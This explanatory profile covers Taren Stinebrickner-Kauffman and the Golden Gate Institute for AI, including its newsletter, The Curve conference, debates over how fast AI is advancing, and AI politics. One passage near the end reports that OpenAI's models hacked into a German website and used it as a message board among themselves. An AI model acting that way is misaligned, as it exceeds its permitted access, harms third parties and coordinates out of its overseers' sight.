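# Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman's writing on AI progress and policy

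## Who Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman is and what she publishes

Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman is an Australian-American activist and the chief executive of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a San Francisco think tank that she founded in 2025 with Steve Newman and Rachel Weinberg. The institute runs The Curve, a yearly invitation-only conference in Berkeley for people who disagree about AI. It also publishes the newsletter *AI Soon* and the Substack *Second Thoughts*, which compares competing views on how fast AI is advancing and what the consequences will be. Newman started the Substack on his own before the institute existed, and it takes some care to tell his views from hers.

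### Career before the institute

She graduated in mathematics from Duke University in 2004 and then worked in political and consumer campaigning, including at MoveOn.org, Avaaz and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions. In 2011 she founded SumOfUs (renamed Ekō in 2023), an online group that presses corporations on workers' rights, climate change and similar issues. One of its early campaigns targeted Apple over working conditions at its supplier Foxconn. She ran the group until 2016 and grew it to five million members.

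After working as a senior product manager at the petition site Change.org, she became entrepreneur-in-residence at New Media Ventures, a nonprofit venture capital firm that backs progressive organizations. She became its president in March 2020 and prioritized voting rights and local media early in the pandemic. She stepped down in 2022.

Stinebrickner-Kauffman came to AI through AI Impact Lab, a consulting practice for nonprofits. According to the lab, she was using ChatGPT to get past writer's block on a novel when she saw how much such tools could do for charities and campaigns, and how hard it would be for overstretched teams to keep up with them. The lab studied how AI might change a client's field and how the client's competitors might use it, assessed where AI could save effort, recommended tools and trained staff. It also used its website to demonstrate AI tools, crediting Claude,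 Anthropic's chatbot, as co-author of the text and an image generator for the founder's headshot. Beside each credit, it invited visitors to find out what the same kind of tool could do for their own work.

This is useful evidence that, before the institute, she was optimistic about the tools and concerned that people doing worthwhile work would be too busy to learn them. But it is marketing copy, written in the third person and partly by a machine. Apart from a remark that AI is advancing rapidly, it contains nothing on how far the technology will go or when.

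### The founding of the institute

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), a directory entry, gives 2025 as the founding year and names the same three founders. Newman is chairman and president, Stinebrickner-Kauffman is chief executive and Weinberg is director of events. These roles follow from their earlier work. Newman is a programmer who co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs. According to Roots of Progress Institute's *Steve Newman*, he turned to AI on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, and he wrote about AI in a newsletter called "Am I Stronger Yet?". Weinberg had founded The Curve and first ran it in November 2024. Stinebrickner-Kauffman had run organizations and helped nonprofits use AI. Newman introduced her to his readers as someone who had spent her career "at the intersection of technology and social impact", and mentioned the venture fund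 and the consulting practice.

That introduction is in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, the founding essay, which Newman wrote in the first person in spring 2025. He complains that nobody can make sense of what experts write about AI. His one example is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond human ability.

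*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research, with superintelligence following within about three years. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose 2021 forecast of AI progress Newman calls prescient, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong track record. Around the same time, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", an interview with two researchers from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Newman counted these among the best available sources on the subject. He had worked in technology for 40 years and spent a large part of every day following the news, but he still could not work out how the two projections related.

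In one respect, the disagreement is wider than three years against thirty, because the people with the earlier date were describing superintelligence, which is a more demanding target. In another respect, the comparison exaggerates the disagreement. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues introduced the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, they said they were highly uncertain and offered the scenario to help people prepare. Newman writes that superintelligence could arrive "in as little as three years", which is the early end of a range, and the Epoch figure is the title of a podcast episode. He compares the two numbers without giving a probability for either, so it is hard to know how much the two camps disagree.

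Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon added a third position in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research center on the internet and society, quotes them as objecting to both utopian and dystopian forecasts because they treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

Newman founded an institute over this because, in his view, AI combines high stakes with a pace too fast for expert consensus to form. Needless restrictions, he argues, could deprive the world of better health care and a personal tutor for every child, while a failure to prepare could bring bioterrorism, mass surveillance and upheaval in the labor market. He also believed that confusion was already producing bad decisions. His only example is the failure to adopt basic transparency measures, and he does not show that confusion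 caused it. Opponents may have understood the measures and resisted them for other reasons.

### The editorial method

The institute needed a new title for Newman's newsletter, and "Second Thoughts" describes how it is meant to work. Newman calls announcements, research papers, policy proposals and quick reactions "first thoughts", and there are far too many for anyone to keep up with. The newsletter's writers deliberately wait until others have reacted to a development, then collect the competing accounts and look for what they have in common. Next, they try to identify the question that the remaining disagreement depends on. People in this field call such a question a crux, meaning that somebody in the dispute would have to change their mind if it were settled. Finally, the writers present the ideas to a broad audience "without dumbing them down", as Newman puts it.

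In the founding essay, Newman announced a post that would compare four accounts: *AI 2027*, the Epoch interview, *AI as Normal Technology* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast very rapid progress. The method involves examining the assumptions behind each prediction as well as the prediction itself, because a predicted date depends on many assumptions, and two forecasters can agree on nearly all of them and still be decades apart. A reader who knows which assumption causes the disagreement can watch for evidence on it and ignore much of the rest.

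Some of the material comes from the institute's events. The institute picks a topic, invites people who know it from different perspectives and, where possible, publishes the results. One early result was a post on human activities that AI does not yet do well.

Because the field moves so quickly, waiting for second thoughts means some will be out of date by the time they are published, and Newman's own argument about pace makes this problem worse. Finding a crux also does not resolve it. Readers may learn exactly what the experts disagree about without getting any closer to knowing who is right, though that is still an improvement on hearing one expert say three years and another say thirty.

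The Golden Gate Institute for AI is also not quite neutral among the views it compares. Its mission statement opens with the prediction that AI "will transform the world at an unprecedented pace". Kokotajlo could agree with that, but probably not Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change to take about as long as it did with electricity. Stinebrickner-Kauffman heads the institute and presumably accepts the statement, but it is unsigned and gives no timeline.

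The institute chose four subjects, each with its own questions:

- **Timelines and capabilities:** how quickly AI development will advance.
- **Economic impacts:** how quickly people and firms will adopt AI, what that will do to the economy, and how to spread the benefits broadly.
- **Democracy and governance:** how democratic and other key institutions must adapt.
- **Realizing benefits:** how to unlock and speed up the adoption of beneficial uses.

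The list had barely changed in *The Curve*, the Golden Gate Institute for AI's announcement of the October 2026 conference. Two of the four subjects mention adoption. Catastrophic risk, a large part of the wider argument about AI, has no heading, although the announcement includes risks and national security among the contentious questions. The fourth subject is the closest to Stinebrickner-Kauffman's work at AI Impact Lab, which was to get organizations to adopt useful tools they weren't yet using. There is no record of whether she added it to the list.

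### Her posts, Newman's posts and *AI Soon*

In the founding essay, Newman told subscribers they would be seeing "Taren and Rachel writing here as well". There is little evidence of what she went on to write. Two posts record a contribution from her, and Newman narrates both.

One is the founding essay, from spring 2025. Newman ends it by thanking her and Weinberg for collaborating with him on it, so its account of the institute's purpose and method can fairly be treated as the founders' shared view. The frustration at not understanding the forecasts is Newman's own, and it is telling because he has spent 40 years in technology.

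The other is Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, a collection of Newman's ideas about what still separates AI from AGI. He suggests that language models' superhuman knowledge hides their weakness at working out unfamiliar problems. He then credits Stinebrickner-Kauffman with pointing out the irony that the models know far more facts than any person but routinely get facts wrong, or hallucinate. This is a fair observation about the models of that summer, but it doesn't show that she has a date in mind for AGI or agrees with the other thoughts in the post, several of which are arguments against short timelines.

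Newman's solo work is easier to identify. The Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes the study of technological progress, lists five essays as his: "Software Too Cheap to Meter", "Discarding the Shaft-and-Belt Model of Software Development", "Hyperproductivity: The Next Stage of AI?", "Reflections on The Curve" and "Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable". These essays are context for the debates that *Second Thoughts* covers, and the arguments in them are his.

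There is little to report about *AI Soon* beyond its name and publisher. The Golden Gate Institute for AI mentions only *Second Thoughts* when it describes its publications, and Newman does not mention *AI Soon* when explaining who does what at the institute. The newsletter's starting date, format, readership and writers are therefore uncertain, as is any division of labor between it and *Second Thoughts*.

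## How fast AI is advancing and how to read the evidence

Stinebrickner-Kauffman has no known post of her own on how fast AI is advancing. The closest is a prediction in an early 2024 newsletter issue, from before the institute existed, that the coming year would be among the three most impactful in the history of generative AI. The prediction is reported in Reletter's directory entry *AI for Good*, which lists her as one of two writers, so either could have written it. The issue was for leaders who feared adopting AI too early or too late, and it contains no date for AGI.

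Newman wrote the two long analyses of AI timelines at *Second Thoughts*, "When Decades Become Days: Dissecting AI 2027" and "Lab vs. Life: Dissecting 'AI as Normal Technology'". In *Lab vs. Life*, he writes in the first person, calls the *AI 2027* analysis his previous post, and thanks Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Weinberg for feedback and help. So Stinebrickner-Kauffman commented on a draft, but the judgements in it are Newman's.

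### The case for a fast timeline

*AI 2027* describes a company that trains AI systems to write code and run experiments, then uses them for AI research. This produces better systems, which do the next round of research faster. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expected the early steps to look undramatic. In their scenario for 2025, coding systems take instructions over Slack and make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days, while AI personal assistants struggle to win wide use. Progress speeds up once the systems can do AI research themselves. That work happens inside the company, so it doesn't have to wait for customers such as hospitals or law firms to buy anything.

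Research also needs chips, and a company with a million new AI researchers would still have the same number of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, answers that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. For example, AI researchers might watch every training experiment and stop the poor ones early. Alexander adds that better algorithms account for about half of AI's scaling since 2020. If so, a company with a frozen supply of chips could keep up the old pace by doubling its rate of algorithmic progress. But human researchers made those gains while using a growing supply of chips to test their ideas, so the figure doesn't show how much anyone would discover with a fixed supply.

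### The case for a slow one

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI progress depends on real-world use. Researchers invent a method, developers build a product around it, and people choose to use the product. In the final stage, called diffusion, organizations change their processes, rules and habits to suit it. Researchers can't simply advance faster than diffusion, because they need to learn from actual use.

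Newman illustrates this with two systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. The development of Waymo's self-driving cars goes back about 20 years, but when he wrote in 2025, Waymo still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow. It began offering freeway rides late that year.

*AI as Normal Technology* also cites evidence of a gap between tests and use. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Much of the knowledge AI would need for ordinary jobs is either a trade secret or unwritten.

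Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is much room to improve on human ability. They argue that chance plays such a large part in elections that trained people already forecast them about as well as anything could. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

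Newman reduces the slow case to two assumptions. The first is a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The second is that people will choose to keep supervising AI and paying for safety measures, even when it would be tempting to let the systems run by themselves. He grants that history favors this view, since the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone all spread gradually. He lived through all three and remembers none that felt as big as AI, though he doesn't put much trust in that memory.

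The examples from roads and hospitals are weaker evidence about AI companies' own research, which matters for the rest of the dispute. On roads and in hospitals, mistakes can kill people and outsiders decide what to allow. An AI company that uses its own models for research is its own customer, and it can often find out quickly whether an experiment worked.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

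Much of the evidence on how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

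The same system has a shorter horizon when the required success rate is higher. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, opens a survey of recent progress with the version of METR's graph that uses an 80% success rate. He argues that developments over the past few years have dramatically changed the timeline for AI's major risks and effects, but that a number of limitations persist.

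When Newman discussed the graph in Second Thoughts in August 2025, the horizon had grown from about three seconds to about two hours over more than five years, doubling roughly every seven months. If a horizon H doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is H × 2^(t/d). Small differences in *d* soon produce very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Two-hour horizon after one year | After two years |
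|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 6.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 16 hours | 128 hours |

Newman mentioned in a footnote that the doubling time might recently have fallen to four months, but thought there was too little data to be confident either way.

He was more interested in why the trend exists. A robot that can assemble 10 bookshelves can assemble 20, so it isn't obvious why an AI that can complete a ten-minute project should fail at a twenty-minute one. He argues that longer projects need more high-level skills, such as designing a structure that divides a month's work into parts that fit together. Every project mixes these with simpler skills, and this overlap smooths the curve.

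Newman disagrees with people who expect the doublings to get easier because anyone who can run a one-month project can more or less run a two-month one. Someone facing two months of work might sensibly spend the first two weeks on prototypes or learning a new technique, which would make little sense in a shorter project. He also doesn't think it's enough to divide a long project into short ones and give each to a separate AI agent. When he finishes one piece of a program, he understands the whole slightly better, and an agent whose memory is wiped after each piece loses that understanding.

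He also raises the difficulty of training. Developers let a model attempt a practice task and adjust it according to whether it succeeded, which yields roughly one bit of information per attempt. If each attempt were a month-long project, that would be one bit a month. This seems too pessimistic, since an AI may finish in a day what takes a person a month, and a company can run thousands of attempts at once. Newman still concluded that people underrate the skills long projects require, and that this leads some to predict AGI unrealistically early.

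### What the two camps agreed on in 2025

Kapoor and the lead author of *AI 2027* appeared together at The Curve in October 2025 to discuss what they had in common. The writer and nonprofit director Eli Pariser reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, a guest post for *Second Thoughts*, that both thought the size of coding tasks AI can do independently might quadruple within a year. That means doubling every six months, only slightly faster than the existing trend, so neither man had to concede much. They also thought AI revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026, and that rapid progress in a laboratory was a long way from real-world use. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side considered distant if it ever happens.

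The coding forecast has held up well and may have been cautious. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

On November 12, 2025, the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out their shared expectations. The project began at a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

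Their agreement depends on defining "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. All five expect AI to behave like a normal technology until such systems exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that events would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed them within a decade. But they don't think anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from events in the world as they happen.

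Kokotajlo's side had also come to expect strong AGI later. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November, Kokotajlo's was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033. All five signatories thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that even in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently.

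### Whether AI research will automate itself

Recursive self-improvement is a crux between the camps, because each side has said what it would mean to be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect outside obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to stop better AI designs from leading to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI does all of the research.

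The word "all" matters because any work that isn't automated limits the speed-up. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works only twice as fast, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. With 90% of the work automated, the speed-up is tenfold, and it keeps growing as the remaining share shrinks. Both camps could therefore agree that partial automation would speed up research without transforming it.

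In *Hyperproductivity*, Newman (2025) describes an early version of the loop among programmers, in which small teams use AI to build tools, then use those tools to improve the tools. The programmer Jesse Vincent keeps a library of written skills for Claude. To add one, he has Claude devise a task that it can't do without the new skill, confirm that it fails, install the skill and check that it now succeeds. One enthusiast at Microsoft predicted that programming would last "months, not years" as a career.

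Newman wrote that his belief that full automation of software engineering was years away had been shaken but not broken. The teams he knew of were working on small, new projects, whereas most programmers maintain large, old ones. Their members were also unusually able and chose tasks that suited their tools. He thought the first sign of an intelligence explosion might plausibly be this style of work becoming common inside the leading AI companies, and the few reports he had suggested that this hadn't happened yet.

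In *Import AI 458* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years. His position gives him both inside knowledge and an interest in people believing this forecast, which doesn't measure how much research AI already does.

The AI Futures Project has changed its mind more than anyone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group has therefore dropped its year-old expectation that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. That estimate alone does not show which of the two theories is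 right, because both allow for some acceleration while people still do part of the work. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them much earlier, which suggests that it responds to evidence but also that any single date may not last long.

### Whether test results carry over to real work

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence of whether it could practice law. The exam rewards memorized knowledge, which language models have plenty of, and mostly leaves out the skills that are hard to test. They believe that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

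Newman takes the argument further in Second Thoughts. Critics often observe that a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, simplifies what goes into a task. The question comes with everything needed to answer it, while an employee has to find out which documents matter and whom to ask. Newman says benchmarks also simplify what comes out. A grader marks code correct if it produces the right output, even if it duplicates other code in the program or makes the next change harder. One such answer does little harm, but a program built from thousands of them could become unmanageable. He allows that AI-written programs might instead be easier to manage, since a tireless AI could test and document everything.

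Stinebrickner-Kauffman remarks that well-informed models can still get facts wrong. Such a model can do well on an exam even if it invents some answers, but someone relying on it at work has to know which answers to trust. Newman goes on to ask how models hold so many facts when GPT-4 has, by the best public estimate, 1.8 trillion connections and a human brain has perhaps 100 trillion. He suggests that models may learn things more shallowly, which would save space but make the knowledge harder to apply to anything new.

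In the joint statement, both camps agreed that there is a gap between AI's benchmark scores and its practical ability, but disagreed about its size. They thought AI might outscore the best humans on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's side treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close automation is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

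In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

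This evidence supports Newman's argument well. Two systems with nearly the same test results differed widely when somebody judged the whole work, and most of the faults were ones that a correct-or-incorrect mark would miss. However, the tasks and standards all came from one organization. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, and work that falls short of an employee's can still be well worth having at a small fraction of the cost.

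Mathematics is harder to judge. In 2025 Newman noticed that models solved difficult problems "the wrong way", through an obscure theorem or brute force, and he suspected that solving them with insight would take more than a small advance. AI has since solved famous open problems, but that alone doesn't prove him wrong. He had written that if AI solved such problems without insight, mathematicians might still be needed to advance the field.

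AI's effect on the wider economy has been slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Noahpinion, an economics blog, reports a conference-goer's remark in 2026 that today's capabilities would have astonished him a few years ago, but that he would have expected them to bring much higher growth and a far more transformed world. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes early adoption of a technology from the reorganization of work around it. Programmers have moved from casual experiments to more disciplined ways of managing coding agents, but the talk argues that the reorganization takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering.

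## What follows for institutions and policy

Very little is known of Stinebrickner-Kauffman's own policy recommendations. She has no known post or issue of *AI Soon* about government, democracy, jobs or civil society. Reletter's directory entry for the Substack *Second Thoughts* lists 76 issues and two authors, Newman and Abi Olvera. Olvera, a former diplomat and the institute's research director, has written there about whether AI makes bioweapons easier to create and use. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's profile, which appears below Newman's introduction to the publication, describes her work as "helping society navigate the AI transition".

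Her work as an organizer is better documented, and it includes an interview at The Curve in 2025 with a prominent opponent of AI from the American right.

### The argument for bringing opponents together

The founding essay in Second Thoughts is about the needs of policymakers, corporate leaders and civil society, but it offers them almost no specific policy. Instead it recommends a process, which is to get people who disagree into the same room. The argument has four steps:

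1. AI is moving too fast for experts to reach a consensus.
2. Leaders cannot act well while experts talk past one another.
3. Confusion has already blocked modest measures such as transparency rules.
4. Bringing opponents together will therefore lead to better decisions.

This assumes that progress is fast, but not that AGI will arrive by a particular date. The mission statement of the Golden Gate Institute for AI adds that companies, safety researchers, security experts, civil society groups and policymakers work in parallel and have too few places to talk candidly.

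Speed is only part of the reason that experts disagree. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps suggests that some of their apparent conflict came from never having discussed their views with each other. That is a better argument for the institute's work than speed is. But speed limits how long an agreement lasts. One side abandoned part of the statement within a year, and legislatures often take longer than that to pass a law.

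Leaders also may not need the experts to agree. Jedidah Isler, chief science officer at the Federation of American Scientists, heard the competing projections at The Curve in 2025 and remarked that under either one, AI would move far faster than government. If so, agencies have to speed up whichever projection is right.

Governments have already acted, wisely or not, without waiting for the dispute over the date of AGI to be settled. The founding essay mentions the US ban on exporting high-end chips to China. In July 2026, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI had limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess the model. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities.

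A government deciding how much to spend on retraining workers, however, needs some idea of when their jobs will go. Pariser reports that people at the 2025 conference agreed fairly broadly, though with a lot of uncertainty, that AI would significantly disrupt jobs within three to five years. Most thought it was already displacing entry-level workers. Yet even the *AI 2027* team wasn't confident that AI would contribute 1% of GDP by 2028. These views are reason to prepare, but they aren't enough to decide how much to spend or how soon.

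### How The Curve works

The first conference, in 2024, drew 220 people. For the second, the institute partnered with Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and about 350 people came to a cluster of converted houses in Berkeley.

Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025) describes a two-and-a-half-day event designed mainly for private conversation. The organizers encourage people to skip sessions and talk to one another, and they provide a roster to help them find the right people. The sessions lean toward debates, workshops and interviews, and most speakers hold office hours after their talks. Some talks are under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what they hear as long as they don't reveal who said it. A company employee or a congressional aide can therefore go beyond their employer's public position.

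The organizers select participants for a mixture of views, expertise and influence, but they also look for people who expect AI to be transformative, are working to shape it and argue constructively. This leaves out anyone who thinks AI is mostly hype, and probably campaigners who refuse to deal with AI companies. The range of views is still wide. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Kokotajlo and Kapoor, OpenAI's chief economist, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of companies' claims about language models.

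For the results, most of the evidence is testimony. After the 2025 conference, the organizers asked a few participants for their impressions and published them in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. Two of the contributors describe something more specific than good conversation:

- Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, heard dozens of concrete ideas about AI safety and student privacy. She hoped to use some of them in training for union members.
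- Alexandra Givens runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. She wanted people to worry about how much an AI assistant will know about its user once it can read their email and calendar. She found that leaders on the left and right already did, but she left open whether they could agree on a remedy.

Pariser also describes a panel on how AI might help democracy. One example was an early-warning system that looks for chains of events that lead to killings. An AI company built it with human rights lawyers in the Philippines, where half the staff face murder threats. Another example was software that Ukraine uses to award government contracts directly, which leaves fewer openings for corruption. These examples fit the institute's interest in beneficial uses, but the conference only publicized them.

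No known law, regulation or company policy began at The Curve. The published reflections can't show whether one is likely to, since the organizers chose whom to ask and added the bold type, and satisfied guests are the most likely to reply. Nobody seems to have surveyed participants before and after. Better evidence came from the 2024 conference, when one participant, Nathan Young, published a list of things he had changed his mind about, though it covers only one person.

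Most of the recorded criticism of The Curve comes from people friendly to it. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote after the 2025 conference that the distance between The Curve and the rest of the world "remains vast". Pariser enjoyed the talks in which AI company staff speculated about society, but found many of their ideas ungrounded in politics, history or how societies behave. This is both a problem for a conference meant to connect these fields and a reason to hold one.

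The October 2026 speaker list included more representatives of organized interests. The Golden Gate Institute for AI announced two members of Congress, the president of the service workers' union SEIU, Anthropic's chief science officer, the head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Amy Kremer, who chairs the group Humans First. Tickets ranged from $450 for individuals who booked early to $6,000 for supporters who booked late, with discounts for those who couldn't pay.

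### The interview with Joe Allen

Joe Allen was also on that list. Stinebrickner-Kauffman had interviewed him at The Curve a year earlier, when he was transhumanism editor of *War Room*, Steve Bannon's political talk show. Allen strongly opposes transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and disease. According to Pariser, he also opposes surveillance and most AI, from a "somewhat apocalyptic Christian point of view".

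Pariser calls it the most packed session of the conference, but he doesn't report her questions or Allen's answers. He suggests that Allen resonated because he spoke in a moral and spiritual tone that few others used. Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, also told the conference that many of the questions AI raises are spiritual. The crowd may have agreed with Allen, or may just have been curious about an opponent people in AI rarely meet.

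Allen's own account is mostly a joke about ideological mutants and the need to protect his brain. He admits that something about the atmosphere "made learning irresistible", but doesn't name anything he learned.

In the interview, Stinebrickner-Kauffman puts the institute's method into practice with someone whose objections go well beyond timelines, though this isn't evidence that she shares his views. Pariser saw two kinds of politics at the conference. Advisers to Biden and Trump largely agreed with each other, while people outside such circles, in both parties, were angry about AI. Union leaders likewise said that some of their members objected to their engaging with AI companies at all. Joining a weekend of dialogue therefore hurts these leaders politically, and the people who trust AI least may be the hardest to represent at such an event.

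### A possible coalition and a shared demand

After attending the 2025 conference, Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, suggested that Bay Area alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, could form a coalition with the hard right. He cited the "horseshoe theory", according to which the two ends of politics are closer to each other than to the center. Both groups seemed to him to worry that AI could damage society so badly that companies should be very careful about deploying it.

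Polls from 2026 suggest that such a coalition would have voters. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% consider it almost certain.

The partners would have trouble agreeing on what to do next. Many alignment researchers want somebody to build superintelligence safely. Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University, listened at the conference to one who had grown more optimistic about his method for doing so. Allen would see the success of such a method as a defeat. A coalition like this could support a delay or a ban on particular uses, but it would probably split over a licensing system that eventually let companies go ahead. It might also win support on a different issue. The head of a right-leaning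 AI safety group told Pariser that the most energizing messages she had tested were about chatbots that prey sexually on children or drive them to suicide.

Sabrina Ross, a privacy and AI policy director at Meta, argued that pessimists and optimists both want transparency, but for different reasons. Pessimists want to catch early signs that a system is dangerous or doesn't do what its developers intended. Optimists think openness builds trust, which leads more people to adopt AI.

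These reasons support the same rule only when the news is good. Someone who wants early warnings needs companies to disclose their worst failures, and those disclosures could put customers off. For example, in May 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the public did and kept it quiet. Because they already knew what had happened, better discussion among experts would not have made them disclose it, though a legal duty to report might have.

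Clark had acknowledged a similar conflict at his own company. In the closing session of the 2025 conference, he said that Anthropic hoped to bring about regulation by studying the most advanced systems and telling politicians and the public what it found. But some of the harms it exposed might lead to lawsuits against it, so he raised the idea of legal protection for companies that report on themselves. Pariser believed Clark was sincere but thought Anthropic's strategy was one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. He compared it to founding an oil company out of concern for the climate, in order to be open about its harms and get the whole industry regulated. His main doubt was that the strategy would take roughly $100 billion, and investors of that size usually get what they want.

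### Whether expert agreement was what had been missing

Within months, a California law provided a test of the institute's claim about transparency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025, and a New York Times summary listed by the University of Missouri System (2025) called it one of the nation's strongest sets of AI rules. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Forecasters still disagreed by years about when AGI would arrive, so passing the law can't have depended on consensus about that. But Newsom had convened a group of academics whose report that June recommended more transparency. This partly supports the institute, because it suggests that experts can help by agreeing on a measure even while they disagree about the future.

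*Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) reports that a draft executive order on self-regulation by leading developers stalled in August 2026. In September, according to Hashim and colleagues, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that whoever wins AI wins. In the same polling, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. The president had by then heard from the companies themselves, and his stated reason was competition with China, so Washington is a harder case for a defender of the institute who says that he misunderstands the risks.

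Some opponents of regulation clearly understand AI, though they may be wrong about what regulation would do. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Many members of the public have a different objection, which agreement among experts can't remove. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on AI populism, cites a Pew study in which 76% of AI experts expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 24% of the public. "Disruption has winners and losers," the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told The Atlantic for *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), and many Americans doubt they will be among the winners. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun (2026) expects most people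 in AI politics to care chiefly about how the technology affects beliefs and agendas they already have. Sun writes that AI populists don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful, because they object to the social change it represents. A conference could help experts understand that objection, but it would not give anyone a larger share of the gains.

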